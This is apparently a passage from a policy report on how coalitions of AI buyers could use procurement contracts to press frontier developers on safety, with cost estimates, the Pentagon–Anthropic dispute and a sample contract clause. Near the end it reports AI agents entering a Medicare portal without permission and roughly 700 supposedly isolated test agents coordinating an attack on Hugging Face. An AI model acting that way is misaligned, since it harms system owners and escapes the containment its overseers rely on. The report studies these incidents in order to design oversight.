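Campaigners then need a sponsor inside the institution who will propose the condition as their own idea and defend it in meetings that outsiders cannot attend. A chief information security officer or privacy officer is usually the best choice, because their job already includes asking suppliers difficult questions. A professor who studies AI safety could vouch for the technical side. Campaigners should approach these people quietly before organizing a protest, since an official who seems to give in to a demonstration may lose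 influence with colleagues.

The sponsor should raise the condition before the institution writes its request for proposals, when including it only means adding a line to a draft. Once bids are in, adding a requirement could mean restarting the tender, and after the contract is signed, the supplier has to agree to the change. Three of the city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted how they had negotiated a contract, but only after the product had caused harm. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls. If there is no tender, as with Cal State's first contract, the security review may be the last chance to raise the condition.

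### Ranking the buyers

The table ranks four kinds of institution, with 1 the best for a campaign. Spending is what a typical large institution of each kind pays for frontier AI. Fit is how easily that institution could put a condition on a developer's conduct into a contract and hold to it. The rankings are judgments, because nobody publishes comparable spending figures for all four kinds.

| Buyer | Spending | Openness to campaigners | Fit with the tactic |
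|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2: up to $13 million a year in the largest known contract | 1: senates, unions and students all have a voice | 1: direct contracts with developers and a research interest in testing |
| Large employers | 1: heavy use by programmers and agents | 4: contracts are private and few staff have a union | 2: strong security review, but mainly concerned with their own systems |
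| Cities | 3: many small purchases | 2: public records and elected councils | 3: much of their AI bypasses tenders or comes through resellers |
| Pension funds | 4: office use only | 3: some elected trustees, but a narrow legal duty | 4: far more influence as shareholders |

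## Estimating whether the coalition's money would move a developer

In a 2023 discussion of whether AI safety could copy the campaigns for cage-free eggs, a former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, said that a company usually gives in to a campaign when resisting would cost it at least as much as complying. He based this rule on experience rather than statistics and called it an oversimplification, since people in companies sometimes just want to do the right thing. Even so, before a coalition of AI buyers threatens a developer, it should estimate what resisting and complying would each cost that developer.

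Applied to purchasing, the rule is:

S × q × m × T + L ≥ C

The left side is the cost of resisting and the right side is the cost of complying.

- S is what the coalition's members pay the developer in a year.
- q is the share of that spending that would credibly leave, meaning the share the developer expects to lose if it refuses.
- m is the profit margin, the part of each lost dollar that the developer would have kept after the cost of serving those customers.
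- T is the duration, the number of years the business would stay away.
- L is the indirect losses, such as other customers who leave after bad publicity.
- C is the compliance cost over the same years, less any benefit to the developer's reputation. A developer may add something for the risk that giving in once will invite more demands.

### The coalition's share of revenue

Cal State pays OpenAI $13 million a year, the most that any university is known to pay it. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August 2026. In late September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Cal State's contract is about 0.03 percent of the August figure and 0.02 percent of the September figure. A hundred contracts of that size would bring in $1.3 billion a year, or about 2 to 3 percent of OpenAI's revenue.

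Anthropic's figures are more reliable, because it had to publish its accounts before it listed its shares in November 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. A hundred contracts the size of Cal State's would be about 2 percent of that annual revenue, and it would take more than 500 to reach 10 percent.

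The coalition's money looks even smaller next to a developer's growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters. A hundred buyers each paying as much as Cal State would bring in $325 million a quarter, and growth at that pace would replace that revenue in less than a week.

A coalition of universities alone is therefore unlikely to spend enough for a developer to notice in its revenue. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The whole University of California, at $1.2 million a year plus extras, would barely be among them. An employer with 5,000 programmers who use AI heavily could spend $6 million a year at list prices, so a few dozen such employers would add more than most university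 systems could.

### What a departure would cost

Most of Anthropic's customers could leave quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or quit with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned that quarter. But it has been offering discounts to customers who accept multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend and no right to cancel. Every coalition member that takes such a discount lowers q until its contract ends.

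Even if members could leave, a developer facing the first coalition would have good reason to expect most of them to stay, because no AI campaign is known to have ended a contract. It would expect more of them to leave if a rival already met the coalition's condition and some members had tested the rival's product.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after paying to run its models for customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. By that measure, losing a dollar of sales now costs the company about seven times as much profit as it did in 2025. After also paying partner fees and marketing, it kept 66 cents in the first half of 2026.

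These are averages, however, and the loss from one departing customer could be much smaller. Anthropic says its customers want more computing power than it has. If a university left, the company could sell the freed capacity to someone else, perhaps at a higher price, and lose almost nothing. In a slump, a lost customer would save Anthropic very little, because it must pay its cloud suppliers much of what it has promised them even if its customers use little, so m would be close to 1. A coalition would have the most leverage when demand for AI is weak, but demand was strong at the end of 2026.

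### A cheap condition and a costly one

Suppose a developer expects that refusing the coalition would lose it a fifth of the coalition's spending for three years, and that it keeps 66 cents of each dollar. The fifth and the three years are invented for illustration, and the 66 cents is Anthropic's margin, used because OpenAI's is not public. Excluding indirect losses, refusing Cal State would cost OpenAI $13 million × 0.2 × 0.66 × 3, or about $5 million. Refusing a hundred such customers would cost about $515 million.

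Meeting the coalition's conditions would cost the developer money, and the costs used here are also invented. Suppose that promptly notifying buyers of serious incidents costs $2 million a year in staff and lawyers, or $6 million over three years. Suppose another condition delays each major new model by a month. If the developer's revenue is $68 billion a year and a new model would have raised it by a tenth during that month, each delay costs about $370 million in profit. Six delays in three years would cost about $2.2 billion. The table shows how much of the coalition's spending the developer would have to lose to match these costs.

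| Condition | Invented cost over three years | Share that must leave: one contract like Cal State's | Share that must leave: a hundred such contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt incident notices | $6 million | 23% | 0.2% |
| One-month delay to six releases | $2.2 billion | Not enough even if all leaves | 87% |

A single large university could thus come close to winning incident notices, while nearly all of a hundred would have to leave together to win a delay. The result for incident notices is fairly robust. Even if the developer could resell most of the freed capacity and lost only 10 cents of each dollar, losing less than 2 percent of the spending from the hundred contracts would still be enough to move it. The result for delays is less certain, because a shortage of computing power would also make a delay cheaper by letting the developer keep its machines busy with the older model.

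The $2 million for notices is probably the weakest estimate. Sending a notice costs little, but its contents might lead to a lawsuit or frighten other customers. A developer that expects more incidents would count those losses as part of the compliance cost, so it might fight a reporting duty that a purchasing officer considers trivial.

### Eggs have a price

The campaigner who proposed the rule doubted that it favored activists in AI. A food company can switch to cage-free eggs within weeks or months and pays perhaps 10 or 20 percent more for one ingredient. It therefore knows roughly the most that giving in could cost, and a moderate-sized campaign can cost it more. This helps explain why so many companies kept their promises to switch. A campaign funder counted almost 1,000 that had done so, or 88 percent of those whose deadline had passed.

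An AI developer that falls behind its rivals can't limit its losses in the same way. Even Google, with more than 90 percent of the web search market, went into "code red" over a rival's chatbot. The campaigner argued that if leading in AI is worth as much as developers believe, a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses to win any safeguard that slowed a developer down. He compared AI developers to oil companies, which have put up with decades of bad publicity because selling oil is so profitable.

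Anthropic's prospectus gives this objection some support. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, and as a claim that the business will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A condition that slowed this work would threaten the whole company, whereas more expensive eggs threaten only part of a restaurant's margin.

But a short delay does not seem ruinous. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company switched both off for every customer until the department relented, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 percent the next quarter, though it might have grown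 faster without the interruption. If a buyer asks for a one-month delay, the developer can estimate the cost, which it can't do if the buyer asks it to hold a model back until someone proves it safe.

Conditions that cost a developer little to meet avoid the objection altogether, which is a strong argument for starting with them. But they can also be nearly worthless, and the inequality doesn't measure how much a condition reduces risk.

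The campaigner later became less sure of his objection, because competition also makes it more expensive for a developer to resist. If a small lead over rivals is worth billions, anything that erodes it is expensive, including losing customers to a rival. A coalition has an advantage over a protest march because it can move its money from one developer to another. But the argument only works if the loss is large enough to affect the race. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to thezvi. A hundred contracts the size of Cal State's would bring in about 1 percent of that in a year, so losing them would not by itself slow the company.

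A university's students could be worth more to a developer than the fees the university pays. If one in ten of Cal State's 470,000 students later paid OpenAI $240 a year only because they had got used to ChatGPT at college, OpenAI would receive about $11 million a year, nearly as much as the contract. This example is invented, but developers sell to universities for a few dollars a student, which suggests that they expect something similar. A developer would also lose these future customers if the university switched to a rival, but it might keep them if the university only canceled, because many students would continue using the free version.

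Anthropic's investors could also lose money, now that its shares trade publicly. The company is worth more than $1 trillion, so a fall of a tenth of a percent would cost shareholders over $1 billion, close to the value of the hundred contracts for a year. News that a group of well-known universities had rejected its safety practices might cause a fall that size, though it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily trading. Shareholders also could not easily force a change. Thezvi notes that a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters.

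### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best available test of what a very large buyer can get from a frontier AI developer is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in the winter of 2026. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that in talks over how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon was asking for fewer restrictions, whereas an AI safety group would ask for more.

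Anthropic refused. In February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. Hegseth carried out the threat in March.

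The contract itself gave the Pentagon little leverage. Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, the contract's $200 million would be about 1 percent of a year's revenue, even if the Pentagon had paid it all within a year. Mint reports that all government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

The indirect losses were potentially much larger. Hegseth implied that no company doing business with the military could deal with Anthropic, which would have forced many large firms to choose between the two. The actual order was narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of them unaffected. Even so, Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according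 to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report in Adevărul that draws on Reuters and Al Jazeera. That is at least ten times the value of the contract, but the estimate comes from a company suing over the damage, and no court has checked it.

*Anthropic's risk factors include the end of humanity* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. The company added that customers might delay or drop purchases, or insist on extra protections in their contracts. Customers who insisted on such protections would be setting conditions on a developer, though out of worry about losing their supplier rather than about its safety.

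Anthropic has still not given up its two limits. The inequality implies that it either valued them at more than the billions it says it lost or expected to lose less. It may also have expected to gain from refusing. It won praise and some of OpenAI's customers by refusing, and its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first quarter and the third. Most of that growth surely had other causes, but it made the losses easier to bear.

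The courts have split on the designation, which the Pentagon based on two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck it down under one of them as retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send it updates, which gave it the means to influence what the military was using. The court did not require malicious intent. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

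Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings in favor of the executive since 2018. The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war activities.

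After nine months, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic as a supplier but had not changed the company's policy. It had the backing of a presidential order and control over what its contractors use, which no university or city has. This is discouraging for anyone who thinks a big enough buyer can get what it wants. Anthropic had made smaller changes in the ordinary course of business, fixing earlier cases in which Claude refused the government's tasks. The company would adjust its product for a customer, but it would not give up a commitment it had made publicly and thought important.

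A safety coalition could do better with Anthropic than the Pentagon did, because it would be asking the company to act on its stated beliefs rather than against them. Some staff would welcome the request. The coalition might not have this advantage with a developer whose leaders think the condition is pointless, and the Pentagon case suggests that such a company might be willing to lose a lot rather than agree.

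Leaving was also hard for the Pentagon. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Mondaq gives the Pentagon's deadline for ending all work with the company as September 30, nearly seven months after the designation. A developer would have noticed that even an angry buyer with a national security argument could not stop at once, and it would assume a lower q for a university whose staff like the product.

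### If several developers refused together

The Pentagon had an alternative to Anthropic because OpenAI reached an agreement with it at the height of the dispute. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to drop them. The September ruling makes force more plausible. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* observes that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. But a designation bars the Pentagon from buying from a supplier, so designating every frontier AI developer would mean giving up the most capable models. A joint refusal would probably have gotten Anthropic better terms, or at least a longer negotiation.

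Developers could use the same strength against a safety coalition. If no rival accepted the coalition's terms, a university could carry out its threat only by giving up frontier AI, and few would. Suppose the share that would credibly leave fell from 20 percent to 2 percent. Refusing a hundred Cal States would then cost about $51 million over three years, still well above the $6 million for incident notices but far below the cost of the delays. Refusing one would cost about $500,000, so even the largest university would lose its chance of winning incident notices by itself. The developer would also no longer risk losing students to a rival, though it would still risk bad publicity.

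If developers jointly refused a cheap condition, the refusal might not last, because the first to accept would spend $6 million and could compete for up to $1.3 billion a year in contracts. Developers would have no such incentive to accept the costly condition, because one that delayed its models alone would risk losing far more customers than the coalition could bring it.

Holding back a model would cost a developer less if every developer waited the same month, because much of the cost comes from customers who move to a competitor's newer model. Thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only with the rest of the industry. A coalition that wanted delays would therefore need every leading developer to accept the condition from the same date, and its members would need to buy from enough of them that the coalition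 could withhold business from each.

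## Writing a condition that buyers can check and enforce

A single large university might come close to getting prompt incident notices, but whether it learned anything from them would depend on how the condition was worded. Public buyers already have standard wording for AI contracts. Hardly any of it covers what a frontier AI developer does inside its own laboratory, so a campaign would have to write most of its condition from scratch.

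### What existing templates ask

The GovAI Coalition began in 2023 after vendors hesitated to give the city of San José information about privacy and data use, which helps explain the questions in its templates. The table covers every question in the coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, the form that vendors fill in for public agencies.

| FactSheet items | What the vendor describes | Developer's conduct? |
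|---|---|---|
| Overview, purpose, intended domain | What the system does and where to use it | No |
| Training data | Sources, updates, and whether the vendor obtained and licensed all of it legally | Partly, on copyright and consent |
| Test data, performance metrics | How the vendor tested the system and how well it did | No |
| Model information, inputs and outputs | The type of model and what it connects to | No |
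| Update procedure | How often the model changes and whether customers can keep the old one | No |
| Bias, robustness, best and worst conditions | Known errors and how the vendor handles them | No |
| Explanation, human override, accessibility | Whether people can understand, correct and use the system | No |
| Local rules, data protection | Relevant laws and security certificates | Partly, on the company's general security |
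| Monitoring, reporting problems | How customers spot and report faults | No |
| Independent studies | Outside research on bias, accuracy or unequal effects | No |
| Responsible AI strategy | A link to any broad policy | Partly, if the link leads to a safety framework |

A vendor can complete the form without mentioning tests for dangerous capabilities or the security of its model weights. The last item comes closest to covering these topics, but a vendor can answer it with just a web link. The District of Columbia's *AI Procurement Handbook* reuses the form and includes a sample completed by a fictional company. The company's entire answer to the last item is that its strategy is on its website.

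The coalition's vendor agreement has more force because purchasing officers attach it to the contract as a legal rider. Gehami, Doty and Jacquez (2024) presented members with a draft that had eleven headings: review, performance, algorithmic bias, human oversight, explainability, notice, incident response, process, ongoing monitoring, training and auditing. The finished version has ten provisions, according to the GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024).

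Everett, Washington, signed a contract in July 2026 whose terms match those headings almost one for one. The City of Everett's *Govstream Service Agreement* (2026), worth $460,000 over two years, requires the supplier to give the city the means to measure accuracy, show that it manages bias, let staff override the system and explain how it reaches its results. The supplier must also notify residents if the city asks, obey the laws on data access and appeals, watch for faults and train city staff. The city may audit any relevant work process or document at no extra cost, but only to confirm compliance with the agreement. The agreement has no terms about how anyone trains or contains a frontier model, so the audit right doesn't cover those subjects.

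In the City of Everett's *AI Supplemental Terms*, the supplier represents that its AI feature "has been developed and will perform in compliance with all applicable laws". If the feature runs on a frontier model, a lawyer could argue that this phrase covers the laws on how the developer tests the model. That reading is a stretch, since the supplier was presumably thinking of its own work.

Other templates have the same focus. The California Department of General Services' *GenAI Special Provisions* require contractors to disclose the quality of their training data, and the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) recommends evidence of bias testing and a right to audit how vendors handle data. The European Union's model clauses require risk management throughout the contract, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, but only for the system the agency is buying.

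The way agencies decide what to examine also works against a conduct condition. Under the GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), staff rate a system's risk by how badly it could harm the people it affects and whether those people can opt out. A chatbot that helps staff draft memos would probably be rated low risk and get little scrutiny, whatever other systems its developer was training.

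### What the law already requires

A condition that repeats the law wastes whatever leverage the buyers have. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model they release. They have 15 days to tell the state's emergency services office about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of such incidents and report serious dangers.

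New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed adds detail and calls for evaluation by outside experts in most cases. Campaigners should also check Illinois's SB 315, particularly on audits, before they draft a condition.

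Buyers can still ask for several things that these laws don't require. Developers send their incident reports to regulators, and a university that pays for the model may never see one. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and events that point to a catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody could easily fall outside it. The law also requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to hire any.

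Penalties in the United States are modest. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic was taking in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the autumn of 2026. Losing Cal State's contract would cost OpenAI more, $13 million in annual revenue. The EU can fine a company 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is far more than any coalition of universities could withhold.

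### Holding a developer to its framework

The simplest condition would require the developer to follow its published safety framework. This adds almost no burden if the developer already planned to do so, and California law already requires it. But a developer can change its framework during the contract.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and relied instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If a university had signed a contract in January requiring Anthropic to follow "its published safety framework", the pause pledge would have been binding for only a few weeks, and Anthropic could have dropped it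 without breaching the contract. SB 53 wouldn't have helped, because it lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The contract should therefore attach a dated copy of the framework. Developers already do something similar. An OpenAI enterprise agreement for US government buyers incorporates by reference the company's policies and the web page where customers place orders.

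A dated copy would almost certainly not have saved the pause pledge, because no university spends enough to keep it in place. But it would have given the university warning of the change and the right to end its contract early.

Developers can reasonably object that frameworks have to change as models do, and that they can't follow a different old version for each customer. A joint condition partly answers this, since all the coalition's members can attach the same version to their contracts. The contract can also let the developer strengthen its framework freely. Buyers and developers would still argue over what counts as weakening. Anthropic, for example, could present its new risk reports as an improvement. Letting a buyer end the contract if it dislikes a change is simpler than making it prove in court that the change weakened the framework.

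The condition also favors developers that promise little, because a detailed framework contains more commitments that a company could break than a short, vague one. If many buyers adopted the condition, developers' lawyers would start trimming frameworks. To prevent this, buyers would also have to set minimum contents, such as which capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when a model has them, and these are much harder to negotiate.

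Each year, a buyer could ask a senior executive at the developer for a signed statement of compliance and compare it with the developer's published test reports. This would catch an obvious breach, such as a model released without the promised tests, but it would not settle a dispute over what the framework meant, like the one between The Midas Project and OpenAI.

### Notice of incidents

A notice condition needs a definition of an incident, a deadline and a rule for when the deadline starts to run. Existing contracts are weak on all three. Everett's supplier must investigate an AI incident "at City's request" and then report its findings "promptly", so the city has to learn of the incident from somebody else first. Everett's definition covers harm or near-harm from the feature the city uses. The City of San José's incident response template is slightly broader, covering any alleged harm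 or near harm in which an AI system is implicated.

Near misses matter because they reveal a failed safeguard before anyone gets hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both near misses and the threshold for mandatory reports among the main choices in designing a reporting system. A low threshold could send a purchasing office so many reports that nobody reads them. It would be better to name a few events that are easy to recognize, such as a model entering someone else's computer system without permission or a thief copying a model's weights.

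The 72-hour notice period should start when the developer has reason to believe an incident has happened. If it starts only when the developer has "determined" that one occurred, the developer can delay the notice by putting off that decision. The period is short, but the first notice can be a few lines, with a full account later. A short notice is also safer, because details of an unfixed weakness sent to a hundred universities would soon leak.

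This is the easiest condition to check. Break-ins tend to become known eventually, through the victim, a journalist or a regulator, and the buyer then only has to check whether and when it was notified. The main loophole is that a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so the condition slightly rewards poor monitoring.

### Outside audits

An audit could cover what buyers can't observe, such as whether the developer ran the tests it promised or kept experimental models isolated. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of MiDAS, a fraud detection system that Michigan bought for $52 million under a contract with no meaningful provision for an independent performance audit. Between 2013 and 2015, the system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud. An auditor could have checked a sample of the accusations and found that 93 percent were false. Auditing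 an AI developer is harder because there is no comparable set of cases with right and wrong answers.

The *Procurement language generator*, a set of template terms for buying algorithms, recommends that the buyer pay the auditor, to avoid a conflict of interest, and that the auditor have open access to the contractor's technical systems. The auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement to protect trade secrets. A city could rarely afford such an audit alone, but a coalition could split the cost. A hypothetical $2 million audit would cost a hundred buyers $20,000 each.

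The money matters little to the developer compared with having to give outsiders access to its most valuable secrets and take its engineers away from other work to answer their questions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to let in outside evaluators, which should make the request easier, though those evaluators may not report to customers.

The contract also has to define the audit's scope and what the auditor may tell the buyers. Otherwise, a developer could hire a friendly firm to confirm that it has a safety framework and call that an audit. The Fair Labor Association similarly let apparel brands choose their own monitors. The buyers' auditor should answer a few factual questions, such as whether, before releasing a model, the developer completed each test its framework requires. If the auditor were asked whether a model is safe, its lawyers would hedge the answer too heavily for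 it to be useful.

### Protection for whistleblowers

The Worker Rights Consortium learned of most abuses from workers. Employees of AI developers could also report problems if they weren't afraid to speak. Vox reported in May 2024 that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

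A condition could bar the developer from retaliating against anyone, including contractors, who reports a safety concern to a regulator or to the coalition's auditor. It could also bar any employment or exit agreement that forbids such reports. Buyers could easily check the agreements by reading the developer's standard versions. Retaliation is much harder to detect, because the developer can give another reason for dismissing someone.

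This condition would place little burden on the developer, apart from the risk that somebody reports something embarrassing. But state and European law already provides some of this protection, and purchasing offices are poorly suited to receiving confidential warnings about a laboratory. The condition would be more useful alongside an audit, which would give employees someone qualified to talk to.

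### A minimum grade

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the leading developers. A buyer could require a minimum grade with one line in a contract, and would need no technical staff because the panel does the assessment.

But no company had scored above a C+ by the end of 2025. Requiring a B would have excluded every frontier AI developer, and requiring a C+ would have admitted Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a nonprofit that works on public purchasing, advises buyers not to name specific models or platforms in their requirements. Setting the minimum grade after seeing the companies' grades would be nearly the same as naming specific products.

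The institute can also change its method during a contract, and a developer graded just below the cutoff would complain that it lost the business because of a campaign group. The complaint would have some merit, because the graders rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell them. A company can therefore improve its grade by writing more, which may not make it safer.

The index would work better as a small part of the score in a tender. The District of Columbia's evaluators rate each factor from 0 to 5 and award the corresponding fraction of the available points. If safety practices counted for 10 points, a developer rated "good" (4) would get 8 and one rated "poor" (1) would get 2. That six-point difference could decide a close contest without excluding any developer. Evaluators could use the index as one piece of evidence for their rating.

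### A sample clause

The most promising combination is a dated framework, prompt notices and an audit limited to those two promises. A clause might read:

> 1. For the term of this contract, the Developer will follow its safety framework dated [date], attached as Exhibit A. It may strengthen the framework at any time. It will give the Buyer 30 days' notice before removing or weakening a commitment, and the Buyer may then end the contract without penalty.
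>
> 2. If the Developer has reason to believe that one of its models, whether on sale, in training or under test, has entered a computer system without the owner's permission, it will notify the Buyer and the owner in writing within 72 hours. It will send the Buyer a full account within 30 days.
>
> 3. Once a year, the Developer will provide an auditor, chosen and paid by the coalition, with the records and interviews needed to check its compliance with paragraphs 1 and 2.
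>
> 4. If the Developer breaks a term, the Buyer may withhold or reclaim 10 percent of its fees for each month, or part of a month, until the Developer corrects the breach. The Buyer may end the contract if the Developer does not correct the breach within 30 days, or if the Developer sends a second late notice within a year.

The clause only works if the developer signs it, so a reseller would first have to get the developer's written agreement. The first draft of the federal government's AI clause similarly required contractors to ensure that the AI companies supplying them accepted the government's terms, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. Microsoft might be able to get such an agreement from OpenAI, but a small software firm is unlikely to.

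### The Medicare portal

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10.

Under the sample clause, OpenAI would have had to notify Australia by September 3 at the latest, or by August 4 if it found out at the start of August. Its notice would therefore have been between 7 and 37 days late. The clause requires notice as soon as the company has reason to believe there was an intrusion, so any time OpenAI spent confirming what had happened would not excuse the delay.

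The duty to tell the owner would have mattered most here, because the Australian government could have checked its records and closed the gap sooner. A university in California could have done less with the notice, though it might have restricted what OpenAI's agents could do on its own network. If Cal State had signed the clause, it could have reclaimed about $108,000 for each month or part of a month that the notice was late. A hundred buyers of that size could have reclaimed about $11 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, but it would have given the company's lawyers a reason to contact the Australian government in the first week.

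The clause would not have stopped the agent from entering the portal. Nor would it have helped if OpenAI had never noticed.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

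The clause covers the attack because it includes models under test. Everett's terms would cover it only if the agents had been part of the software the city used. But the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on July 23, ten days after the attack ended and a week after the victim announced it. Buyers would have gained little beyond an early statement of who was responsible.

Preventing the attack would have required better containment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The first paragraph of the clause would have applied if the attached framework had promised to isolate agents during tests. An auditor might then have found the weakness, but only if the yearly visit had come before July and included that test environment.

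If OpenAI had sent its notice on time and kept every promise in its framework, it would have owed the buyers nothing, even though its agents had attacked another company. If the attack itself triggered a penalty, every honest notice would cost the developer money, and it would have more reason to call an attack a technical fault. Buyers would probably learn more under a clause that penalizes only late notices. A coalition that also wanted to punish the attack could let its members leave after any serious incident without having to prove a breach.

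### Who checks and what a breach costs

Three groups check compliance with this clause. The buyer's contract manager keeps the dated framework and records when each notice arrives. The coalition's auditor compares those notices with the developer's internal incident log, which would show when the developer first knew of each incident. Journalists, researchers and victims provide an outside check on both. The coalition's staff would have to combine this evidence, since a single city's contract manager is unlikely to read METR's reports.

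The contract has to specify the remedies for a breach, because ordinary damages would be close to zero. A court normally compensates a buyer for what it lost. If OpenAI skipped a safety test and nothing went wrong, Cal State would have lost nothing that it could prove. A price reduction set in advance avoids that problem, but it has to be moderate, since American courts often refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment.

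A cure period, which is time to correct a breach before facing further consequences, is useful for the promises in a framework. Everett gives its supplier 30 days to fix a system that fails the city's requirements, and the supplier must then prove that the system is ready or admit that it isn't suitable. The same period would let a developer run a test it had missed. A cure period can't undo a late notice, so the sample clause counts repeated lateness separately.

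Non-renewal is the easiest remedy to use, because the buyer doesn't have to prove anything or hire a lawyer. But Cal State's contract runs until 2029, and a developer may not worry much in 2026 about a threat that far away. Ending the contract early is quicker but hurts the buyer more. Everett's terms let the city make its supplier switch off an AI feature immediately, and one possible fix is replacing it with a system that doesn't use AI. To make the same threat, a university with 500,000 ChatGPT accounts would need a second supplier ready and some months of continued service while it moved.

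### Vague promises and paper compliance

Developers will often sign a condition if it is vague enough. Vendors that join the GovAI Coalition's registry pledge to follow "the responsible AI practices outlined by the Coalition", which commits them to very little that anyone could test. Similarly, Everett's supplier must meet "the highest industry standards". If a developer agreed to "rigorous" testing and "prompt" notice, a campaign could announce a victory and then find that nothing short of a disaster would breach the contract.

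Vendors can answer even precise questions without giving useful information. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues examined 39 FactSheets that vendors had completed for the GovAI Coalition. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those referred to a performance measure. Twenty-two vendors disclosed little or nothing about their training data, and one wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". When invited to share their responsible AI strategy, many left the space blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was in progress.

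The coalition mainly checked whether vendors had filled in the form and left each agency to judge the answers, regardless of the agency's expertise. Several vendors saw the form as an advertisement, partly because the coalition published the answers in a searchable registry. They also worried about lawsuits and competitors. These vendors were mostly small firms eager for government customers, whereas a frontier AI developer has more to hide and needs the sale less.

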